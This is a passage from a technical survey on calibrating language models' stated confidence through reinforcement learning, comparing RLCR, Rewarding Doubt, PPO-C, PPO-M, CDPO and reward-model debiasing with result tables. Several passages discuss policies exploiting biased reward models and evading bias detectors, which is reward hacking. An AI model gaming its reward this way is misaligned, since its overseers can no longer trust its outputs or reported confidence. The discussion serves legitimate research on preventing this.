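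Damani and colleagues confirmed this in a toy task. The policy saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. With the logarithmic score, it nearly always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. With the quadratic reward, it predicted 34.4% of draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. The collapse didn't occur on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy there was 59.5% with the logarithmic score and 62.1% with the quadratic reward.

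Another way to protect accuracy is to train only the stated confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) has the policy write an answer, then treats that answer as fixed and uses PPO to update only the confidence rating that follows. The logarithmic score used as the reward therefore cannot reinforce wrong answers. The method limits the confidence to between just above 0 and just below 1 to keep the reward finite.

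### Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

Damani and colleagues call training on the quadratic reward RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They used GRPO to train the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, from which they had removed none, one or both of the two relevant ones, so some questions were much harder than others. The policy wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what could be wrong and a confidence from 0 to 1.

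The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. The classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. The other tasks are six sets of questions, not used in training, on facts, common sense, science and mathematics.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUC | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
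| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Unlike PPO-C in the settings studied, RLCR improved AUC as well as ECE, so its policy did more than learn to state lower confidence. But its ECE of 0.21 on other tasks is still large. The improvement also depended on the model. When training started from Qwen3-8B, RLCR had an ECE of 0.23 on HotpotQA, compared with 0.36 for the correctness reward.

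An average over several tasks can hide large differences between them. On CommonsenseQA, all the methods answered about 90% of questions correctly. The policy trained on correctness alone always stated a confidence between 85% and 100%, so it looked well calibrated there by coincidence.

Rewarding the policy for declining to answer was less effective. Damani and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. This teaches the policy only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.31.

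### Rewarding Doubt and a test of PPO-C

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with confidence ratings from 0 to 10. They also tested PPO-M and PPO-C, which adds to the evidence on PPO-C from Leng and colleagues.

| Method | ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| PPO-M | 0.326 | 0.527 | 57.5% |
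| PPO-C | 0.361 | 0.544 | 52.6% |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Probe of internal activity | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

PPO-C did no better than asking the untrained model. If both were overconfident at every level, average confidence was 0.89 for PPO-C's policy and 0.98 for the untrained model, but PPO-C's policy also gave more wrong answers. The comparison favours Rewarding Doubt because it learned from labelled TriviaQA questions, but it shows how much better a policy can do with labels.

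The probe had a slightly lower ECE but transferred less well to MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, where its ECE was 0.210, compared with 0.115 for Rewarding Doubt. On CommonsenseQA, Rewarding Doubt had about the same ECE as the untrained model (0.293 vs. 0.282) but a higher AUC (0.639 vs. 0.543).

### Calibration training with PPO

Wu and colleagues used PPO with the quadratic reward to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, and measured a smoothed version of ECE that does not use bins.

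| Source of confidence | Accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 |
| PPO, correctness reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 |
| PPO, quadratic reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 |
| PPO's value model | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 |

The method in the last row does not require the model to state its confidence. When the reward depends only on correctness, PPO's value model minimises a squared error that is in effect the Brier score, so the value model's estimate at the final token can serve as the confidence. The best-calibrated confidence estimates on this test were therefore a by-product of ordinary PPO, but using them requires keeping the value model after training.

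Written confidence transferred better to SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. The smoothed ECE was 0.821 for the untrained model, 0.665 for the value model and 0.459 for the policy trained on the quadratic reward. That policy answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly, so it was still far too confident. Its AUC improved from 0.561 to 0.704, which suggests that some ability to recognise mistakes carried over from mathematics.

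### A narrow starting range and the cost of writing confidence

A proper reward can only reinforce confidence levels that the policy writes, a limit that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* identified. Policies often start with a narrow range of levels. Llama-3-8B mostly rated its answers 8 or higher before Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained it. In Damani and colleagues' runs, training with the correctness reward produced a policy that put nearly all its ratings between 0.9 and 1.

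This may explain why adding calibration afterwards worked less well than RLCR. Damani and colleagues took the policy trained on correctness and applied the Brier reward only to its analysis and confidence. ECE on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but AUC was only 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suspect that the earlier training made the policy's outputs too uniform, or that learning accuracy and calibration together helps both. Training can still overcome a narrow start, as it did when Llama-3-8B's ratings spread across the scale under Rewarding Doubt.

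Reasoning about uncertainty also lengthens responses. On HotpotQA, RLCR responses averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 after training on correctness alone. Telling the RLCR policy to skip this reasoning shortened its responses to an average of 113 tokens but raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-trained policy to reason about uncertainty reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than the extra text.

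In their mathematics runs, Damani and colleagues first taught the policy to imitate 500 analyses written by a stronger model. This improved its calibration, but its accuracy on other tasks was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR. The policy often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. A one-line warning in the prompt raised accuracy to 49.8%.

### How GRPO's scaling causes overconfidence

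Later processing of the reward can spoil calibration even with a proper scoring rule. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of biological experiments. The model stated the probability, from 1% to 99%, that reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in cells. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual result.

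| Algorithm | ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Accuracy was nearly the same because it depends only on whether the stated probability is above or below 50%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation damaged calibration.

This example uses the Brier score, for which Bereket and Leskovec found the same bias in GRPO's advantages. Suppose the true probability of a strong effect is 70%, and a group has two responses, one stating 70% and the other 80%. Both responses are about the same experiment, so they are scored against the same result.

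| Result | Reward for 70% | Reward for 80% | Standardised, 70% | Standardised, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong effect (70% of cases) | −0.09 | −0.04 | −1 | 1 |
| No strong effect (30% of cases) | −0.49 | −0.64 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | −0.21 | −0.22 | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The response stating 80% earns 0.05 more than the one stating 70% when the effect occurs, and 0.15 less when it doesn't. The larger loss outweighs the more frequent gain, so the honest answer, 70%, earns more on average. But GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which makes the two gaps equal. The response stating 80% then comes out ahead overall because it scores higher in 70% of cases, and GRPO makes it more likely.

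The same would happen with 98% and 99%, so the policy's stated probability keeps moving towards the end of the scale. In a simulation with 20 categories of question, Bereket and Leskovec found that GRPO pushed the stated probability to the maximum for every category with a true probability above 50%, and to the minimum for every category below 50%.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, extend the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. In large groups, an update with GRPO's division is equivalent to training on the original scoring rule with different outcome probabilities. If outcome $k$ has a true probability of $q_k$, and $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of the rewards when $k$ occurs, the policy learns to state

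$$\tilde q_k = \frac{q_k/\sigma_k}{\sum_j q_j/\sigma_j}$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. The two probabilities match only if the rewards vary equally under every outcome. Subtracting the group's average reward does no such harm.

With two outcomes, the formula also shows why the error grows. If a policy's stated probabilities are all close to $c$, the odds of the new target equal the true odds times the odds of $c$, under both the Brier and the logarithmic score. When the true probability is 0.70, a policy that states 0.70 gets a target of 0.84, and once it states 0.84, the target rises to 0.92. For any true probability above 0.50, the target stays above the stated probability until the policy reaches 1.

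With three or more outcomes, the division can instead flatten the probabilities or shift them between outcomes. The division made forecasts too extreme when Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air to search dated news articles and forecast events from a prediction market. Their Brier score sums the squared errors over all outcomes, so it ranges from 0 to 2, and lower is better.

| Training reward | Brier score with division | Without division |
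|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Logarithmic | 0.779 | 0.687 |

Invalid forecasts, which got the worst possible score, account for roughly half the gap in the first row. With division, 121 of 3,188 forecasts were invalid, compared with 3 without it. In the second row, few forecasts were invalid either way (10 and 13), so division made the probabilities themselves worse. Accuracy did not differ significantly in either comparison once invalid forecasts were left out.

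The mechanism is clearest in forecasting, where every response in a group is scored against the same outcome. In question answering, some responses to a prompt can be right and others wrong, so the direction of the error is harder to predict. Damani and colleagues left out the division by the standard deviation in their RLCR runs. Standardising each reward separately helped Liu and colleagues balance several rewards, but it would bring that division back.

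### Prompts without a right answer

All of these methods need a way to decide whether an answer is right. Most requests in open-ended conversation have no single right answer, so there is no $z$ to compare with the stated confidence. Even factual questions are difficult when the answer is free text, because the grader must score different wordings of the same answer consistently. For this reason, Ye and colleagues train only on questions with a fixed list of outcomes.

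Errors in the grader affect calibration directly, because the policy learns the probability that the grader will accept its answer. If a grader accepts every correct answer and 20% of wrong ones, the best confidence to state for an answer with a 50% chance of being correct is 0.6.

Claims within a long answer can vary in reliability. Wu and colleagues had the policy state a confidence for each step of a mathematical solution, took the lowest as the confidence for the whole solution, and compared that with the final result. With GPT-5 judging the individual steps, AUC rose from 0.617 to 0.788. This method avoids labelling every step but still needs a final answer to check, which advice or creative writing doesn't have.

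Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest, but did not test, replacing the label with the output of a language model acting as judge or a reward model trained on human preferences. For instance, $z$ could be the Bradley-Terry probability that people would prefer the response to a reference response. The average quadratic reward would then be highest when stated confidence equals this probability, a property PPO-C's linear formula lacks. But the policy would be stating its chance of winning a comparison, which may have little to do with whether its claims are true. As with PPO-C, length bias in the reward model would carry over into the stated confidence.

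Developers can also combine the approaches by requesting confidence only on labeled prompts and using the reward model for everything else. The policy would then never learn its confidence ratings from a biased score. Whether good calibration would carry over to conversation is unknown, because all the transfer tests described here used questions with checkable answers. Corrections such as PPO-C are therefore still relevant mainly when developers want stated confidence on open-ended prompts, where no objective measure of calibration exists to show whether the corrections work.

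## Correcting the score or retraining the reward model

On prompts without an answer key, developers depend on a reward model. If it is biased, they can correct its scores or retrain it. Leng and colleagues tried both for bias related to stated confidence, using the same prompts and PPO settings. Other researchers have compared the two approaches for length bias and for reward hacking in general.

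### How PPO-M retrains the reward model

PPO-M fine-tunes an existing reward model before PPO begins. Leng and colleagues took about 2,500 preference pairs from each of twelve public datasets covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. Where a dataset included quality scores, they kept only pairs whose scores were far apart, so that a low confidence rating would usually suit the rejected response.

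Each pair becomes four examples. The chosen response $y_c$ appears once with a random high rating $h_c$ (7 to 10) and once with a random low rating $l_c$ (0 to 3). The rejected response $y_r$ also appears with a high rating $h_r$ and a low rating $l_r$. If $R$ is the score and $\hat x$ is the prompt with an instruction to rate confidence, the loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(R(\hat x, y_c, h_c) - R(\hat x, y_c, l_c)\big) - \log\sigma\big(R(\hat x, y_r, l_r) - R(\hat x, y_r, h_r)\big)$$

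The first loss term falls when the chosen response scores higher with the high rating than with the low one, and the second falls when the rejected response scores higher with the low rating than with the high one. Suppose a biased reward model gives the chosen response 2.5 with the high rating and 1.5 with the low one, and gives the rejected response 1.0 with the high rating and 0.2 with the low one. The terms are then 0.31 and 1.17, so most of the loss comes from the rejected response. If fine-tuning changes the rejected response's scores to 0.4 with the high rating and 0.8 with the low one, the second term drops to 0.51.

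The loss never compares the chosen response with the rejected one, so the reward model could in principle stop scoring the better one higher. Fine-tuning was short, with one pass through the data for the Llama3-8B reward model and two for Mistral-7B. The following table shows how the Llama model's preferences on RewardBench changed, excluding ties.

| Preference | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response over rejected, no ratings | 83% | 82% |
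| High rating over low on a chosen response | 97% | 64% |
| High rating over low on a rejected response | 94% | 38% |
| Rejected response with high rating over chosen with low | 52% | 31% |

The reward model kept its ability to rank ordinary responses and lost most of its general preference for high confidence ratings. However, it often gives a higher score to the wrong rating. More than a third of rejected responses still score higher with a high confidence rating, and more than a third of chosen responses score higher with a low one.

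Leng and colleagues also tried adding the ordinary preference loss, which compares the two responses. The policy trained on that reward model had a mean ECE of 0.453 over the six question sets, compared with 0.375 for PPO-M, and scored 7.75 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.05. The PPO-M figures here come from the main results because those in the paper's own comparison are probably mislabelled.

### What PPO-M rewards

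The loss determines how much the reward model should pay for confidence. What follows is a derivation, not a finding of Leng and colleagues. Suppose that responses like a given one are the chosen response in a share $q$ of the training pairs, and let $g$ be the score with a high rating minus the score with a low one. The average loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(g) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-g)$$

and is lowest at $g = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. High confidence therefore earns 2.20 points if $q$ is 0.9, nothing if $q$ is 0.5, and −0.85 if $q$ is 0.3.

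PPO-M gives the policy almost the same all-or-nothing incentive as PPO-C. At the KL coefficient of 0.01 used for Llama, a $q$ of only 0.51 multiplies the odds of a high rating by about 55 at the optimum. Ratings from 4 to 6 never occur in the fine-tuning data, and the loss treats 7 and 10 alike. PPO-M therefore isn't a proper scoring rule either. It can teach the policy when to give a high or low rating, but not which rating matches its chance of being right.

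PPO-M avoids PPO-C's problem with offsets between prompts. Its incentive compares two ratings of the same response, so any constant the reward model adds to the scores of all responses to a prompt cancels out.

However, $q$ measures whether people would choose a response over a typical alternative, not whether it is correct, so a well-written wrong answer can have a high $q$.

### PPO-M and PPO-C compared

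Leng and colleagues trained each model in four ways: ordinary PPO, PPO with confidence requests and the original reward model, PPO-M, and PPO-C. The second is the fairer baseline because PPO-M and PPO-C used the same confidence requests. For Llama, they also combined PPO-M and PPO-C. They tested the trained models with direct answers and with written reasoning before the answer. The ECE and AUC columns show unweighted means of the published results on the six question sets.

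| Model and training | ECE, direct | AUC, direct | ECE, reasoning | AUC, reasoning | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before PPO | 0.426 | 0.551 | 0.348 | 0.570 | 7.34 | 10.0 |
| Llama, PPO | 0.411 | 0.545 | 0.298 | 0.579 | 8.00 | 14.6 |
| Llama, PPO with requests | 0.459 | 0.506 | 0.348 | 0.538 | 7.81 | 13.4 |
| Llama, PPO-M | 0.375 | 0.556 | 0.256 | 0.573 | 8.05 | 14.1 |
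| Llama, PPO-C | 0.334 | 0.542 | 0.208 | 0.575 | 7.87 | 13.7 |
| Llama, both methods | 0.436 | 0.556 | 0.282 | 0.579 | 7.82 | 14.7 |
| Mistral, before PPO | 0.396 | 0.550 | 0.342 | 0.570 | 7.65 | 9.2 |
| Mistral, PPO | 0.401 | 0.540 | 0.337 | 0.557 | 7.84 | 10.5 |
| Mistral, PPO with requests | 0.412 | 0.536 | 0.333 | 0.554 | 7.83 | 11.7 |
| Mistral, PPO-M | 0.327 | 0.516 | 0.272 | 0.602 | 7.95 | 9.9 |
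| Mistral, PPO-C | 0.353 | 0.539 | 0.296 | 0.596 | 7.92 | 11.4 |

Both methods reduced mean ECE on both models. PPO-C reduced it more on Llama and PPO-M reduced it more on Mistral, whether or not the models wrote out their reasoning. When they did, PPO-C had the lower ECE on all six question sets for Llama, and PPO-M had the lower ECE on all six for Mistral.

That consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because all six results for a policy come from the same training run and the paper reports no variation over repeated runs. If a run happened to end with lower confidence than usual, ECE would improve on every set where the policy was overconfident. For Mistral, the setup also differed in that the KL coefficient was five times as high, the policy's learning rate was a fifth as large, and the reward model had different training data and twice as many passes of PPO-M fine-tuning. Any of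 these differences could have changed the order.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues found the opposite order for Llama when they tested it on trivia questions, so the available results don't establish that either method is better in general.

Neither method clearly reduced helpfulness. PPO-M scored slightly higher than ordinary PPO on MT-Bench for both models and slightly lower on Arena-Hard. PPO-C scored lower on both benchmarks for Llama and higher on both for Mistral. These differences are small and inconsistent enough to be noise.

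Combining the methods gave a worse ECE than either alone, and for direct answers, a worse ECE than ordinary PPO. Leng and colleagues suggest that the retrained reward model relies on a confidence rating, which PPO-C removes before scoring. Poorer ranking can't be the whole explanation, since the model ranked responses without ratings about as well as before fine-tuning. But PPO-C also depends on how far each score is from the average, and fine-tuning may have changed those distances.

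### Why a lower ECE is weak evidence here

A policy that gave every answer the same confidence rating could have beaten both methods on mean ECE, although its AUC would be 0.5. If a Llama policy matched PPO-C's accuracy on direct answers but always rated its confidence 8 out of 10, its mean ECE would be 0.300, compared with PPO-C's 0.334. A Mistral policy with PPO-M's accuracy and the same constant rating would reach 0.272, compared with PPO-M's 0.327. With written reasoning, the constant rating would also give a lower mean ECE, at 0.194 against 0.272 for Mistral and 0.164 against 0.208 for Llama.

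On TruthfulQA, the Llama policy trained with ordinary PPO favoured a confidence rating of 10, while the PPO-M policy favoured 9. Much of the improvement in ECE could therefore come from giving every answer a slightly lower rating.

After either correction, the policies were still far from recognising their mistakes in school mathematics. Without written reasoning, all the policies answered only about 10% of GSM8K questions correctly. Llama's ECE was 0.884 after ordinary PPO, 0.839 after PPO-M and 0.803 after PPO-C, so even the best policy remained extremely overconfident. Written reasoning raised Llama's accuracy to around 75%, which lowered its ECE to 0.257, 0.191 and 0.155 respectively, a far larger reduction than either correction produced.

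ECE can also improve while AUC gets worse. On TruthfulQA with direct answers, PPO-C lowered Llama's ECE from 0.425 to 0.349, but AUC fell from 0.544 to 0.486. With 817 questions, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.02, so 0.486 is consistent with chance. The policy's ratings moved closer to its accuracy on average but contained no detectable information about which answers were right.

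The AUC results with written reasoning are more encouraging. Both methods raised mean AUC compared with PPO with confidence requests, by 0.04 to 0.05 on Mistral and by about 0.04 on Llama. On Llama, however, this only returned AUC to roughly the level of ordinary PPO, because asking for confidence while using a biased reward model had lowered it.

### Extending PPO-M to direct preference optimisation

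In DPO, the policy itself acts as the reward model, with an implicit score of

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Leng and colleagues put this score into the PPO-M loss and added the result, with a weight $w$, to the ordinary DPO loss. They call the method calibrated DPO, or CDPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO-M}}$$

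The two versions of a response differ only in the rating, so the probabilities of all earlier tokens cancel when one version's score is subtracted from the other's. The added terms therefore directly train the probability of each rating after a given response. Unlike PPO, CDPO can raise the probability of a 2 after a poor response even if the policy has never written a 2.

They started from published DPO models and used a weight of 0.5 for Mistral and 1 for Llama. As a control, they continued ordinary DPO on the same preference pairs without the confidence terms. The following results are for direct answers, again averaged over the six sets.

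| Model and training | ECE | AUC | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO | 0.395 | 0.553 | 7.83 | 13.4 |
| Mistral, more DPO | 0.325 | 0.541 | 7.83 | 14.3 |
| Mistral, CDPO | 0.264 | 0.609 | 7.85 | 15.9 |
| Llama, DPO | 0.498 | 0.532 | 7.67 | 15.9 |
| Llama, more DPO | 0.488 | 0.538 | 7.52 | 15.2 |
| Llama, CDPO | 0.329 | 0.579 | 7.68 | 14.7 |

CDPO is the only method in the paper that clearly raised mean AUC for direct answers on both models. Its ECE is almost exactly that of a constant rating of 8 (0.266 for Mistral and 0.330 for Llama), but its ratings partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

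The control matters for Mistral because more than half of the reduction in ECE came from the extra DPO training alone. CDPO also didn't lower ECE on every dataset. On SciQ, Mistral's ECE was 0.085 after the original DPO, 0.015 after more DPO and 0.097 after CDPO, although AUC rose to 0.724. The policy may have become underconfident, since it answered 89% of the questions correctly.

The Llama results come from different starting models than the PPO runs, so they can't be compared with PPO-M or PPO-C. The Mistral runs shared a starting model, and CDPO did better than either PPO method on both ECE and AUC, though the training data differed.

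### Other ways to change the reward model

Developers can also try to make the reward model more robust in general, without targeting stated confidence. Fu and colleagues included three such methods in their PPO comparison on Gemma2-2B:

- ODIN trains two output layers, one to follow length and one to be uncorrelated with it. PPO uses only the second.
- WARM trains several reward models and averages their weights into one. This run used five, with different learning rates and random seeds.
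- Regularisation adds a squared penalty to the reward model's training loss.

The table adds these methods to the earlier results for raw scores and PAR, the sigmoid of the centred score.

| Method | Win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Regularisation | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
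| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The policy trained with ODIN wrote the longest responses of any method in the comparison, even though ODIN is designed to remove length bias. Like the policy trained on raw scores, it had stopped giving usable answers, so the length may be a result of that failure. The KL coefficient was very low, so these runs are a better test of whether a method still works under strong optimisation than of whether it removes a particular bias.

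WARM's win rate held up during the first pass through the prompts but declined in the second, while PAR's stayed high. Averaging can cancel errors that differ between the five models, but it probably can't remove a bias they all learned from the same preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues found this limitation in groups of reward models whose scores are combined.

PAR performed best in this comparison, but Fu and colleagues developed it and tested the competing methods at one setting each. They note that PAR could be combined with changes to the reward model, but they haven't tested this.

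#### Fitting the shape of length bias

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, compared a length penalty on the score directly with retraining. Their own method, FiMi-RM, retrains the reward model in three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, which picks up a length bias.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's score from the length of the response alone. Its output $\hat r$ should correlate with the score $r$ as strongly as possible.
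3. Train the reward model on the usual preference loss plus $|\rho(r,\hat r)|$, the absolute correlation between its score and the prediction. The small network and the reward model take turns, switching every eight steps, so that the network can find any length bias that remains.

The network's estimate of the bias rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token can't match this. Suppose the bias adds 1 point over the first 100 tokens and nothing afterwards. A penalty of 0.01 per token is right for a 100-token response but takes 3 points from a 300-token one, which is 2 too many. A penalty small enough to be right for the longer response would remove only a third of the bias from the shorter one.

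The table shows results with Qwen2.5-7B. The accuracy columns separate test pairs by whether people chose the longer response. The win rates compare each model with the fine-tuned starting model, using GPT-4 as the judge and adjusting for length.

| Reward model | Accuracy, longer chosen | Accuracy, longer rejected | Win rate, best of 8 | Win rate, DPO | Tokens, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 58.6% | 254 |
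| Ordinary with length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 57.7% | 227 |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 244 |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 62.2% | 174 |

FiMi-RM also had the highest win rate after DPO on Gemma2-9B, at 59.5%, compared with 57.8% for the penalty and 57.4% for the ordinary reward model. Overall accuracy on the preference pairs hardly changed. FiMi-RM was less accurate on pairs where people had chosen the longer response and more accurate on pairs where they had chosen the shorter one.

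This favours retraining over a simple penalty, but not over score corrections in general. Zhao and colleagues didn't test Huang and colleagues' regression, and they describe it as assuming a linear relation. It fits a separate line around each length, though, so it can follow a curve. Zhao and colleagues also left out PPO because of the compute it needs. In their DPO test, the reward model only relabelled about 8,000 existing pairs, so the policy couldn't exploit it by generating new responses.

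Like ODIN, FiMi-RM treats the whole link between length and score as bias. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. Retraining therefore doesn't solve the problem of separating bias from quality, which also limits score corrections.

### Trade-offs

#### Data and compute

Score corrections are easier to set up than retraining the reward model. PPO-C needs only a parser and a running average, and the regression uses lengths and scores that training already produces. PPO-M needs up to about 30,000 suitable preference pairs and one or two passes of fine-tuning. WARM, as tested, needed five reward models.

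PPO-M probably requires only modest extra compute for a team that already plans to run PPO. Leng and colleagues did all their training on four GPUs. Access is a more serious obstacle, because a team that can query a reward model but not change its weights can only correct its scores.

#### Reusing the reward model

Retraining builds the correction into the reward model's weights, so the same model can score PPO responses, select the best of several samples, filter training data and rank language models without separate correction code.

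Some score corrections can be reused too. Huang and colleagues used reward models to rank 184 language models by their responses to AlpacaEval prompts. After the regression, the ranking from one reward model, FsfairX, had a correlation of 0.951 with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. The ranking's gameability, or sensitivity to instructions about length, was 20.2% with a fixed length penalty and 10.1% with the regression.

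However, each new use needs enough scored responses to estimate the trend again. PPO-C is harder to reuse because its running average is specific to one training run and has no obvious value outside it.

#### Tuning and reversal

A single number sets the strength of a score correction. A developer can adjust it without changing the reward model, and setting it to zero restores the original scores. Changing the strength of PPO-M requires fine-tuning the reward model again, although restoring the original model only requires keeping its old weights.

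This advantage is smaller than it seems, because the effect on the policy can be seen only after training. Leng and colleagues needed a full PPO run for every setting of PPO-C that they studied. For length corrections, best-of-$N$ selection is a first check that takes less compute. It works equally well for a retrained reward model, so it doesn't favour either approach.

Retraining may also make the start of PPO smoother, though this is an untested inference. If the value model starts from the retrained reward model's weights, its first estimates already reflect the new scores, whereas after a score correction it has to adjust to them.

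#### The need to measure the attribute

Correcting the score requires measuring the attribute in every response during training. This is hardest when the attribute is agreement, because the policy can learn to evade the detector.

Retraining requires measuring the biased attribute only while developers prepare the data, so they can check labels by hand and discard doubtful cases. PPO-M adds confidence ratings to the training responses, so every label is correct by construction. Methods such as WARM don't require measuring any attribute, so they are an option against biases that nobody has identified.

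A retrained reward model must still recognise the attribute in new responses, and the policy can exploit its mistakes just as it can exploit a detector's. These mistakes may be harder to see in the reward model than in a separate detector.

#### Side effects on other judgements

A score correction follows a known formula. A length correction, for example, adjusts two responses of the same length equally, so their order can't change. Retraining, however, can alter any judgement. RewardBench accuracy fell by less than 1 percentage point after PPO-M, which is reassuring, but a new preference for flattery or lists wouldn't show up in that figure. A developer should therefore repeat the whole audit after retraining, including tests for biases that the new data didn't target.

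If retraining removes only one of the reward model's biases, the policy may shift to exploiting another attribute, as it can with a length penalty.

#### Behaviour as the policy changes

Some score corrections can adapt as the policy changes during PPO. PPO-C's running average rises with the policy's scores, and developers can refit a regression on recent batches.

A retrained reward model stays fixed during PPO. If the policy improves until most of its responses resemble the chosen ones in the fine-tuning data, PPO-M will reward high confidence for almost all responses, much as PPO-C does with a fixed average. This prediction follows from the loss, but nobody has tested it over a long run. Developers could retrain the reward model again on the policy's newer responses, but they would need new preference judgements for those responses.

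### Two worked choices

A university group wants to train one chat model with PPO. It pays for access to a company's reward model but can't change that model's weights. Comparing responses to the same prompt, the group finds that 1,000 extra characters add 0.3 points to the reward on chat prompts and nothing on mathematics problems. Human ratings of a sample suggest that longer chat responses deserve about 0.1 points of that 0.3-point increase.

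The group should correct the score by subtracting 0.2 points per 1,000 characters on chat prompts and leaving mathematics scores unchanged. Before PPO, it should use best-of-$N$ selection to compare this penalty with no penalty and with the full 0.3-point penalty. During training, it should check in each batch whether the relationship between score and length has changed, and track confidence, formatting and agreement. If chat responses become shorter than the starting model's and human ratings fall, it should reduce the penalty.

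A company uses its own reward model to train three chat models, choose between sampled responses and filter data. All three chat models will state their confidence, and an insertion test shows that the reward model prefers a high confidence rating on 94% of rejected responses.

PPO-M suits the company better because one round of fine-tuning covers every use. PPO-C would have to run inside each training job and would not help with choosing responses or filtering data. The company decides in advance that the preference for high ratings on rejected responses must fall below 50% and that accuracy on ordinary pairs must not drop by more than 1 point. It doesn't add PPO-C because the combination did worse than either method alone in the one available test.

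The company then trains one chat model with the new reward model and another with the old one, using the same confidence requests and at least two random seeds for each. It compares both with a constant rating of 8. If ECE improves but AUC doesn't, the model has mostly learned to write lower numbers. In that case, the company would do better to collect questions with known answers and train confidence on those with a quadratic reward.
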